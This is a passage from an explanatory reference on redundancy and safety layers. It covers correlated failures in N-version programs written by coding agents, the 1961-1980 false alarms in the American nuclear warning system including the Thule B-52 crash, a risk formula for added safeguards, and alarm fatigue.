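In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical error, drawing the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, and changing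 the tool or the language did not remove the overlap. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from a single program, and a single bad program is the easiest kind to outvote. When two of the three programs shared the geometrical error, they outvoted the correct one.

### Who manages the backups?

Redundant parts need another device to manage them, and that device can fail too. In 1956, John von Neumann proposed building reliable computers from unreliable parts by having several machines work on the same data and taking the majority's answer, which requires a further device to find the majority. An aircraft also needs a device to manage the loss of an engine. Downer describes an electronic supervisor that detects the failure, cuts the fuel, moves the rudder and compensates for the lost thrust.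 If it mistakenly detects a failure, it can shut down a good engine.

Such a manager must be at least as reliable as the most critical thing it manages, and a backup for it would need another manager to choose between the two. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the American aviation regulator that concludes these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Designers hope to make the manager much simpler than the things it manages. That is reasonable for a circuit that compares three numbers, but much less so for a system that must identify which of several complicated machines is faulty.

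Another solution is to give the job to a person, who may get it wrong. The crew at Kegworth had two engines and shut down the wrong one. Regulators assess pilots separately from aircraft, so a designer who hands a decision to the pilot removes it from the calculation of the aircraft's reliability without necessarily making anyone safer. People can also cause physically separate backups to fail together. On a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the oil seals off every one.

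The manager can be very simple when the system has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed, so it never had to determine which program was right. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, which makes its backups harder to manage.

### A general test

The same comparison can be made for almost any safeguard. The test below is this reference's own illustration, not a published formula.

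Suppose a system produces λ dangerous events a year, and the existing safeguards miss each one with a chance of q. The risk before adding anything is λq accidents a year. A new layer of protection then changes several things at once:

- Overcompensation (taking more risks) may raise the number of dangerous events by a fraction b.
- Social shirking (taking less care) may change the old safeguards' miss rate from q to q′.
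- The new layer misses some of the events that the old ones missed. Call the chance of this r.
- The layer causes some accidents of its own, s of them a year.

The risk after adding the layer is (1 + b)λq′r + s, and the layer improves safety only if this is less than λq.

Suppose a system has ten dangerous events a year and its safeguards miss 1 percent of them, so the risk is 0.10 accidents a year. A new layer catches half of what gets through (r = 0.5) but causes one accident every 50 years (s = 0.02). If people respond by taking 50 percent more risks (b = 0.5) and the old safeguards start to miss 1.2 percent of events, the risk becomes 1.5 × 10 × 0.012 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.11 accidents a year, slightly higher than before the layer was added.

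No single fault in that layer would have raised the total risk on its own. If people had behaved exactly as before, the risk would have fallen to 0.07. If they had relaxed but the layer had caused no accidents, it would have fallen to 0.09. A layer that missed only a tenth of what reached it, caused no accidents and did not change people's behaviour would bring the risk down to 0.01. How much people relax or take extra risks varies widely from case to case, and b and q′ are the numbers most likely to be guesses.

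The cases above mostly concern r and s. United 232 and the exploding engines belong under s, while the ash cloud, Ariane and the 27 programs belong under r. r has to be measured when the other safeguards have already failed, because the new layer's ordinary failure rate can be much lower. As calculated from Knight and Leveson's tables, when one program failed, a second one picked at random also failed about 1.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0.05 percent if failures had been independent. Since r can't be greater than 1, a layer that tends to fail along with the others is at worst useless, unless it also causes accidents or changes how people behave.

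By this test, extra layers are also riskier in a system that is already very safe, because a new layer can prevent at most λq, the risk that remains. If that risk is one accident a decade, a layer that causes one every 50 years may easily be worth having. If it is one accident in a thousand years, the same layer makes the system about twenty times more dangerous, even if it catches every remaining event and nobody relaxes because of it.

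These numbers are also hardest to check in very safe systems. American regulators accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is likely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. Downer thinks airliners are nevertheless about as safe as regulators predict, because each new design stays close to older ones with long service records. A designer adding a layer to a new kind of system has no such record, and may have little basis for claiming that s is smaller than the risk the layer is meant to remove.

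## How did safeguards endanger the American nuclear force in the 1960s?

During the Cold War the United States wanted its nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack, so it relied on warning radars, explosion sensors, spare telephone lines and bombers kept in the air. It also wanted the weapons never to go off by accident. In the 1960s several of these safeguards produced false signs of war, and a bomber monitoring a warning radar crashed with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion.

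### Always and never

Political leaders wanted the military to be able to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted it never to have a serious accident or allow an unauthorized use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the *always/never dilemma*. Sagan used the phrase near the end of his 1993 book, in a passage that Milan reprints in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He thought meeting both demands was impossible, but judged that the military had done better than anyone should have expected.

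The demands conflict because a safeguard that stops a weapon from going off by accident may also stop or delay it when someone orders its use. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes one such conflict in the Navy. For many of its weapons, the Navy insisted on a removable part that the local commander held until the decision to fire, but for submarine missiles this reduced readiness too much.

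The government sometimes put safety ahead of military readiness. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) describe one case in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. In 1958, when the B28 hydrogen bomb was about to enter service, scientists discovered that their safety tests had not covered the worst case and that an accident might set off a nuclear reaction. The government drastically slowed production and suspended bomber missions in Europe, at a time of high international tension, until the scientists could switch to a safer design.

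### The warning network

Large radars at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska watched for Soviet missiles and could give about 15 minutes' warning. They served the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which judged whether an attack was under way, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles.

The radars could give false alarms. On 5 October 1960, the radar at Thule detected the moon rising over Norway, and its computers misidentified the echoes as dozens of missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, NORAD went to its highest alert, but the Soviet leader was in New York that day, which made an attack seem unlikely.

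A radar could also go silent, and then SAC had to work out whether it had broken down or the Soviet Union had just destroyed it. To help tell the difference, SAC had duplicate telephone and telegraph lines and the Bomb Alarm System, which Western Union built and which began operating on 1 September 1962. According to NORAD's official history, the system had sensors at 98 places in the continental United States, as well as at Thule and Clear. As computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) explains, the sensors detected the double flash of light characteristic of a nuclear explosion. A display at each command post normally showed green for each sensor. It turned red if the sensor detected a nuclear flash, in the instant before the blast arrived, and yellow if the sensor lost contact for any other reason.

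The third answer was to watch the radar from a bomber. SAC already kept about a dozen nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. From 1961, according to doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, B-52s also flew a secret mission called Hard Head over Thule. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes an armed bomber circling continuously above the base. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether it was still standing.

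All three additions could prevent a war as well as help to fight one, because SAC could use them to tell that a silent radar had only broken down.

### The relay station, 24 November 1961

The bomber over Thule soon proved useful. On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with the Thule radar. An official tried to telephone NORAD to ask why, but that line was dead too. According to a list of false alarms from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan where sources disagree, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, had to decide whether an enemy had cut the links or several separate routes had all failed by coincidence. SAC alerted its bases, and bomber crews started their engines, with orders not to take off without further instructions.

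SAC then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio. The crew contacted the radar station and reported that there had been no attack.

The routes all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T, which had wrongly assured the government that the circuits were redundant.

The false assurance mattered because it could make a breakdown look like an attack. In a hypothetical case, two independent lines that are each out of order for one hour in every thousand will both be out for only one hour in about 114 years. An officer who believes the lines are independent has good reason to suspect an attack when both go dead. But if both lines pass through a relay that is itself out for one hour in ten thousand, they will be dead together for nearly an hour every year. An officer who knew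 about the relay would check for a fault first.

The duplicate lines made the failure more dangerous. Because officers believed they had several lines, the loss of all of them looked like an attack. With only one line, SAC would probably have suspected an ordinary breakdown sooner.

### The bear at Duluth, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces went to DEFCON 3, a raised level of readiness. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the security fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at all the bases in the area.

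Someone had wired the intruder alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed F-106A interceptors to take off. The intruder was a bear, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during DEFCON 3 and believed that World War III had started. The base contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway, and someone drove out from the command center and signalled them to stop.

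Linking the alarms made sense because saboteurs might well strike several bases at once. But it also allowed one guard's mistake in Minnesota to trigger a miswired alarm in Wisconsin within seconds. The ban on practice alerts was presumably meant to prevent confusion, but in this case it removed the pilots' best reason to doubt that the alert was real.

If the interceptors had taken off, pilots who thought they were at war would have been flying with nuclear weapons, and they might have crashed or fired on a friendly aircraft. The take-off would not have started an attack on the Soviet Union, because interceptors are for shooting down bombers.

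Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have covered the same area weren't operating. The office that normally warned of passing satellites had other work because of the crisis. The alert ended after NORAD learned that nothing had exploded at the predicted time. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) documents how test data got into the live warning system again in 1979, with much wider effects.

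The bomb alarm misled people too. When the power failed across the northeastern United States in November 1965, every sensor in the area should have shown yellow, but two in different cities showed red because of circuit faults. Officials would have expected the same pattern if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command center of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

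The faults at Volk Field and in the bomb alarm had probably done no harm until then because those circuits had not been used. A full test would have revealed the wiring error at Volk Field, but a test during the crisis would also have sent the pilots running to their aircraft.

### Thule, 21 January 1968

On 21 January 1968 fire broke out aboard the B-52 on the Thule monitor mission. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at the base, but the fire got worse and the crew had to bail out before they could contact SAC headquarters. The empty aircraft passed over the base and hit the sea ice about seven miles away. *Thule Crash Cleanup Operations* (1968), a government file from that March, estimates its speed at more than 500 knots. The nose crumpled back against the wing and knocked the four hydrogen bombs loose. Their conventional explosives went off, and the explosions and fire spread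 plutonium over the ice. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that crews spent four months removing the contaminated ice, snow and debris.

Sagan devoted a chapter of *The Limits of Safety*, "Redundancy and Reliability", to this accident. He begins with SAC's three sources of information about Thule: direct radio contact with the radar station, the bomb alarm, and radio messages passed on by the bomber overhead. They used different equipment, so it seemed very unlikely that all three would give a false sign of attack at once. But if one of the bomber's own bombs had exploded with a nuclear yield close enough to the base, the direct radio link and the bomber's radio would both have gone dead, and the bomb alarm would have turned red. A Soviet strike on the radar and the bomber would have produced the same three signs.

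Officers would have had trouble guessing that an accident was the explanation, because the president had approved a map of bomber routes that showed no flight near Thule. Someone had apparently changed the route without telling the White House.

Only part of this sequence took place:

| Step | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| The monitoring bomber caught fire near the base | Yes |
| It crashed close enough to disrupt the other two sources | No, it passed over the base and came down about seven miles away |
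| The conventional explosives in its bombs went off | Yes, in all four |
| An explosion set off a nuclear reaction | No |
| The radio links went dead and the bomb alarm turned red | Only the bomber's own radio is known to have been lost |
| SAC concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked | No reliable evidence that it did |

Wentworth repeats a claim by a late friend who had worked in Thule's submarine cable building. The friend said that the aircraft had hit the bomb alarm's cable, that this sent a false nuclear warning to the United States, and that SAC raised its alert level. But he learned about the warning only afterwards, and a broken cable should have turned the display yellow rather than red, the signal for a nuclear explosion. The errors of 1965 show that a false red was possible, but the claim needs support from military records before anyone relies on it.

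The crucial hypothetical step is the nuclear reaction. Engineers call a weapon *one-point safe* if setting off its conventional explosives at a single point will not produce a significant nuclear yield. Usually it won't, because the explosives have to squeeze the core very evenly. But Restricted Data (2014), a blog on nuclear history, notes that some designs needed far less elaborate arrangements, and its answer to whether these could produce a nuclear yield this way is "well, maybe". The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that nobody could guarantee one-point safety for the weapons at Thule. They were B28s, a type that scientists had already redesigned to reduce this risk, so the chance of a nuclear yield was probably small. We can't tell how small from the four explosions at Thule, because even if each bomb had had a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear yield, there would have been about a two-in-three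 chance that none of them produced one.

A weaker form of Sagan's scenario requires no nuclear reaction. The aircraft flew over the base on its way down and could have hit it. Both radio links might then have gone dead, and the bomb alarm, if its circuits were sound, would have shown yellow. SAC would have been in the same position as in November 1961, but without a bomber to contact.

The last step, from a false sign of attack to a war, is the most doubtful. In *False alarms and incidents*, a study of Soviet cases, Podvig (2025) judges that an accidental nuclear detonation probably would not have led to escalation in most cases. Thule may have been an exception, because an attacker would have wanted to destroy the radar first. But the 98 sensors in the United States would have kept showing green, and in 1961 SAC had gone no further than starting its engines. A dangerous alert seems much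 more likely than a launch, though the Soviet Union might have noticed the alert and gone on alert too.

### Was the monitor worth having?

In 1961 a bomber helped SAC as a backup because its radio didn't depend on anything in Colorado, where the fault was. The same kind of backup endangered SAC in 1968 because the fault was in the bomber itself, which was circling above the other two sources of information it was meant to check.

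It's hard to say whether the monitor lowered the overall risk of war. In 1961 it ended an alert that would otherwise have lasted until SAC found another way to reach Thule, and nobody knows what would have happened in that time. In 1968 it caused an accident that contaminated the ice and could, with worse luck, have looked like an attack. But SAC could have had most of the benefit without the worst of the risk by flying the monitor unarmed, since an aircraft doesn't need hydrogen bombs to watch a radar. If an unarmed monitor had crashed, there would have been no nuclear flash for the bomb alarm to detect. Flying it unarmed would have left SAC with one fewer armed bomber out of a dozen or so.

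The United States ended all airborne alert flights the day after the crash. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) says senior defense officials had been trying to stop them for several years. SAC had cut them back after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in 1966. According to Stevens, the flights had become less important because missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the most urgent targets. By 1968, keeping armed bombers in the air therefore had less benefit, while each flight was still about as likely to crash.

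### The bombs did not go off

The strongest counterargument is that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants the United States to take its missiles off high alert, accepts that the record suggests the chance is small. It adds that in most past incidents only one or two of the necessary failures occurred. At Thule, the bombs went through a fire, a high-speed crash and the explosion of their own conventional charges without a nuclear yield, as their designers had intended.

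This record is much stronger evidence about the bombs than about the warning network, where a false alarm can occur without a detonation. It also includes at least one case in which a bomb came very close to detonating. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The break-up pulled the lanyards on one of them, as a deliberate release would have, and as the bomb fell its parachute opened and it went through almost its whole arming sequence. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that five of the bomb's six safety devices failed. Several of those devices were designed to respond to the conditions of a deliberate drop, which the accidental drop reproduced. According to the National Security Archive, only the arm/safe switch, still at "safe", prevented a detonation.

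Goldsboro therefore supports both sides. One cause defeated most of the layers at once, as Sagan would expect, but the last layer prevented a catastrophe. Safety experts also wanted another switch in the cockpit, so that a second crew member had to agree before anyone could release a bomb. This extra layer looks well worth having, because it does nothing when a bomber breaks up and reduces readiness only slightly.

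Some of the weapons in service were also less safe than their designers wanted. Miller and colleagues list several designs that needed further nuclear tests after deployment to improve their one-point safety, including the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. There was no accidental nuclear explosion in those years partly because few of these weapons were in serious accidents.

In March 1968, after talks that had begun the year before, the Defense Department set a clearer safety standard for new weapons. The old one had typically allowed a one-in-a-million chance that a failing component would set off a premature nuclear detonation, without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, the official in charge, saw that if it meant per weapon, the chance of at least one detonation among about 10,000 weapons was about one in a hundred,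 which was politically unacceptable. The new standard allowed each warhead a one-in-a-billion chance over its lifetime in normal conditions, or about one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile, and a one-in-a-million chance in an accident. Nobody could observe enough accidents to check the accident figure. Stevens, who worked on the safety of these weapons for three decades, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

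## Why did the American missile warning system report attacks in 1979 and 1980?

On 9 November 1979 the screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because simulated data from a test had got into the live warning computers. On two days in June 1980 the screens showed attacks again, because a faulty chip had altered the numbers in a routine message sent only to check the lines between command posts. Each time, officers realised within minutes that there were probably no missiles, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

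### Two kinds of sensor, four command posts

By 1979 the United States had satellites that could detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and radars that could then detect the missile itself in flight. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical signs, so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other at the same moment. A hot spot on the ground may look like a rocket engine to a satellite, but no radar will find it flying towards North America. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the June alerts, call this use of two kinds of sensor *dual phenomenology* in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and describe it as a fundamental feature of the design.

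Waiting for both kinds of sensor to agree prevents many false alarms, but it takes time. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive. The northern radars would detect it only about halfway through its flight (Borning 1987, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*). A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner.

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's results with a separate display of data received directly from some of the sensors.

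When something suspicious appeared, the command posts held a conference by telephone. There were three levels:

- In a *missile display conference*, duty officers evaluated the data.
- A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect the forces.
- A *missile attack conference* brought in the president.

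Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, nearly seven a day. Another 147, about two a week, dealt with possible threats to North America. Four incidents escalated to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Two of the four alarms were triggered by real objects in flight. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, got a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference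 Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, followed computer errors. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

### 9 November 1979: a test on the live system

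NORAD was testing software for its new 427M computer system on computers that also handled live warnings. It had recognised the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request was turned down for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack from a test appeared on the live display, and the system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, though he wasn't on board.

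The usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure. His investigators still could not reproduce it after four months of tests.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had found none. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display didn't match the data coming directly from the sensors. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes.

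Sources disagree about how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told the president that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the underground launch centers for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, which fits Brown's account. Brown had a reason to play the incident down, but he wrote within two weeks of it and had access to the records, so his account is probably more accurate.

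Brown also wrote that the military had made a repeat impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without first warning everybody. But test data entered the system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a radar site that wasn't yet in service took a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted either time. Everyone involved in the second test was on an open telephone line and had had 72 hours' notice, which didn't prevent the error but made it harmless.

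### 3 June 1980: zeros and twos

NORAD needed to know whether its lines to the other command posts were working, since a dead line could look like an attack, as it had in 1961. So its equipment constantly sent test messages along them. Each message had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

A small computer called a multiplexer assembled these messages. One of its chips, worth 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each command post, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Borning points out that the messages had none of the standard protection against such errors. Typically, a sender calculates a check number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. If NORAD had calculated a check number before its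 messages reached the faulty chip, the other command posts could have rejected the altered ones.

The same data reached NORAD's own screens by another route, so its officers never saw the false missiles, which helped them stay confident that there was no attack. But they also had no display of NORAD's outgoing messages, so they couldn't see that their own equipment was sending false warnings to the other command posts.

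The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the one in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the false numbers reappeared and kept changing. The timeline below combines the senators' report with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, and Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

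| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 200 soon afterwards |
| Less than 2 | SAC ordered crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| Soon after | The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles |
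| 14 | The Pentagon called a missile display conference, and its screen then showed 220 land-based missiles that had all already landed |
| 24 | The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

By the time of the second conference, every command post was convinced the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

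Calling it set off other precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The National Security Archive reports that it stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft had also taxied into position at its base near Washington, but an officer there held it on the ground, according to a fact sheet the archive published.

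### 6 June: looking for the fault

NORAD still didn't know which part had failed, so it returned its computers to their 3 June configuration and hoped the error would recur so that engineers could trace it. The engineers installed an automatic interrupt that was supposed to stop false data from going out.

The error returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the interrupt failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later, the Pentagon's screen showed six and the screen in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC's alert still lasted 17 minutes.

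NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. If it had done this on 3 June and run the suspect machine with its outgoing lines disconnected, the second alert probably wouldn't have happened. The backup couldn't provide some of the displays that NORAD used to assess an attack in detail. But NORAD had looked for the fault while the suspect machine was still connected and could send bomber crews to their aircraft.

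The faulty-chip explanation is probably right but incomplete. Turning zeros into twos can produce 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six reported on 6 June. Brown later told Carter that NORAD couldn't make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### What NORAD changed

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed the alerts on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. GAO judged that NORAD could have prevented the alerts of November and June. It thought false alarms from the sensors could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

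Hart and Goldwater had worried about the slow rules for buying government computers, but they didn't show that these rules had caused the alerts, and GAO found no connection. GAO blamed the new system's delay of about five years on divided management and an order to use standard military computers. It also counted threat assessment conferences differently from the senators, listing 6 June as a fifth. But according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, the alert stayed below that level.

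NORAD and SAC made several changes. Some removed the hazard, and others added a check on it:

| Change | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line checks in a format with no numbers of missiles | Removed the hazard | An altered digit could no longer look like an attack |
| A separate test facility, costing $16 million | Removed the hazard | Software tests no longer ran on the live computers |
| Temporary use of the backup computer | Removed the hazard | The suspect chip was out of use |
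| Programs that traced each message through its preparation | Added a check | NORAD could detect an altered message |
| A display and alarm for outgoing warnings | Added a check | NORAD could see what it was sending |
| Release of every warning by NORAD's commander | Added a check | He could stop a false warning |
| A permanently open telephone line between command posts | Added a check | Officers could quickly contradict a false display |
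| New orders for SAC's duty officer | Added a check | Under most conditions he compared NORAD's report with direct sensor data before alerting crews |

The new format protected against the June fault better than the other changes did. The interrupt had to recognise the error and act in time, and on 6 June it didn't. With the new format, the same chip could fail in the same way without causing a display of missiles, because line-check messages no longer had a field for missiles.

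The old format presumably had the advantage of testing the same kind of message that NORAD would need in a war, whereas a plain test message shows only that the line can carry a message. NORAD could have tested attack messages separately, at a time when everyone expected them.

Some of the added checks could also delay a true warning. If NORAD's commander must release every message, a slow decision takes minutes that a submarine attack might not allow. The direct sensor lines limit this problem, because the other command posts can see part of the evidence without him. The interim rules are hard to judge fully because the government withheld their contents when it declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

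### How dangerous were the alerts?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. Computers had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly. In their view, starting bomber engines was a reasonable precaution, and many more decisions would have been needed before an attack.

Brown (1980) explained the precaution to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. By 1980 the warning system was good enough to let SAC's armed bombers wait on the ground instead of in the air, but they then had to react to any sign of an attack, however doubtful, or risk being destroyed at their bases. Ending the airborne alert therefore removed the danger of another crash like the one at Thule, but made the bombers more dependent on the warning system. The change was almost certainly worthwhile, since a mistaken engine start is much less dangerous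 than a crash with hydrogen bombs aboard.

According to the National Security Archive, Sagan instead treated these events as normal accidents and saw the false warnings as signs of deeper faults in the design of the command system. He thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape, and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or gone further.

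Borning agreed with the senators that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, but he thought that officers would be less willing to blame a computer during a crisis. He also worried about how the Soviet Union might respond to seeing American bombers prepare to take off. Pentagon officials said that Soviet forces had shown no noticeable reaction on 3 June, but they wouldn't promise the same for another false alert. Even the senators asked whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

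One story suggests that an alert went further than the official accounts say. Robert Gates, later the Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit 3 June better, but Gates blames an exercise tape, which caused the November alert. Somebody may have confused the two incidents, so the story is weak evidence about either.

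The line check clearly started the June alerts. If it had used a different message format, the faulty chip would have spoiled a test message and crews would have stayed in their barracks. But the direct lines from the sensors, which were also a form of redundancy, gave officers the evidence to reject the warnings. Having two kinds of sensor would not have helped an officer who could see only NORAD's combined report, because in both November and June the errors arose after the data had left the sensors. Sagan was right that a safeguard had produced the danger, and the senators were right that the danger was small on those days. The sensible lesson was to keep checking the lines, but with messages that didn't look like attacks.

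A Soviet alarm on 26 September 1983 was harder to resolve. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false, partly because he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The American officers could check a false message against sensors that were working correctly. Petrov's sensors were themselves wrong, and he had to decide before any missiles would have been close enough for Soviet radars to detect. The incident stayed secret for years. Borning, writing more than three years later, could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever had a false alarm.

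## What do too many alarms do to the people who must answer them?

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had one alarm to think about and other data to check it against. Reactor operators and intensive care nurses have a harder job. An operator may get a hundred alarms within minutes, and a nurse may hear well over a hundred in a shift, most of which need no action.

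Too many alarms can cause two different problems. An *alarm flood* is more alarms in a short time than an operator can read and act on. It happens during an emergency, and every alarm in it may be true. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alarms after long exposure to ones that needed no action, and it builds up on ordinary days. In 2012, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant ignored real alarms after a long run of false ones. People who must approve an AI agent's requests one after another may similarly stop reading them.

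### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

When danger is rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous cases but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe ones. In a million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and gives 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

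In general, if p is the share of cases that are dangerous, s the chance of catching a dangerous one and f the chance of a false alarm on a safe one, then

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When danger is rare, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. Even if the detector caught every real danger, only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, f would have to be about as low as the rate of danger, here one in 10,000.

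Now add a second detector of the same quality that fails independently of the first. As with the two smoke detectors in the earlier example, it matters whether either one can sound the alarm or both have to agree:

| Arrangement | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, and either can sound the alarm | 99.99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
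| Two, and both must agree | 98.01 | 100 | 49.5% |

If either detector can sound the alarm, adding the second catches about one more danger in a million cases but also adds nearly 10,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people respond. The gain disappears if people who had acted on every alarm start ignoring just one real alarm in a hundred because of the extra false ones.

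Requiring both sensors to agree looks much better in the table, but it helps less in practice because a single event, such as a patient rolling over, can cause a false reading on both at once.

### Floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

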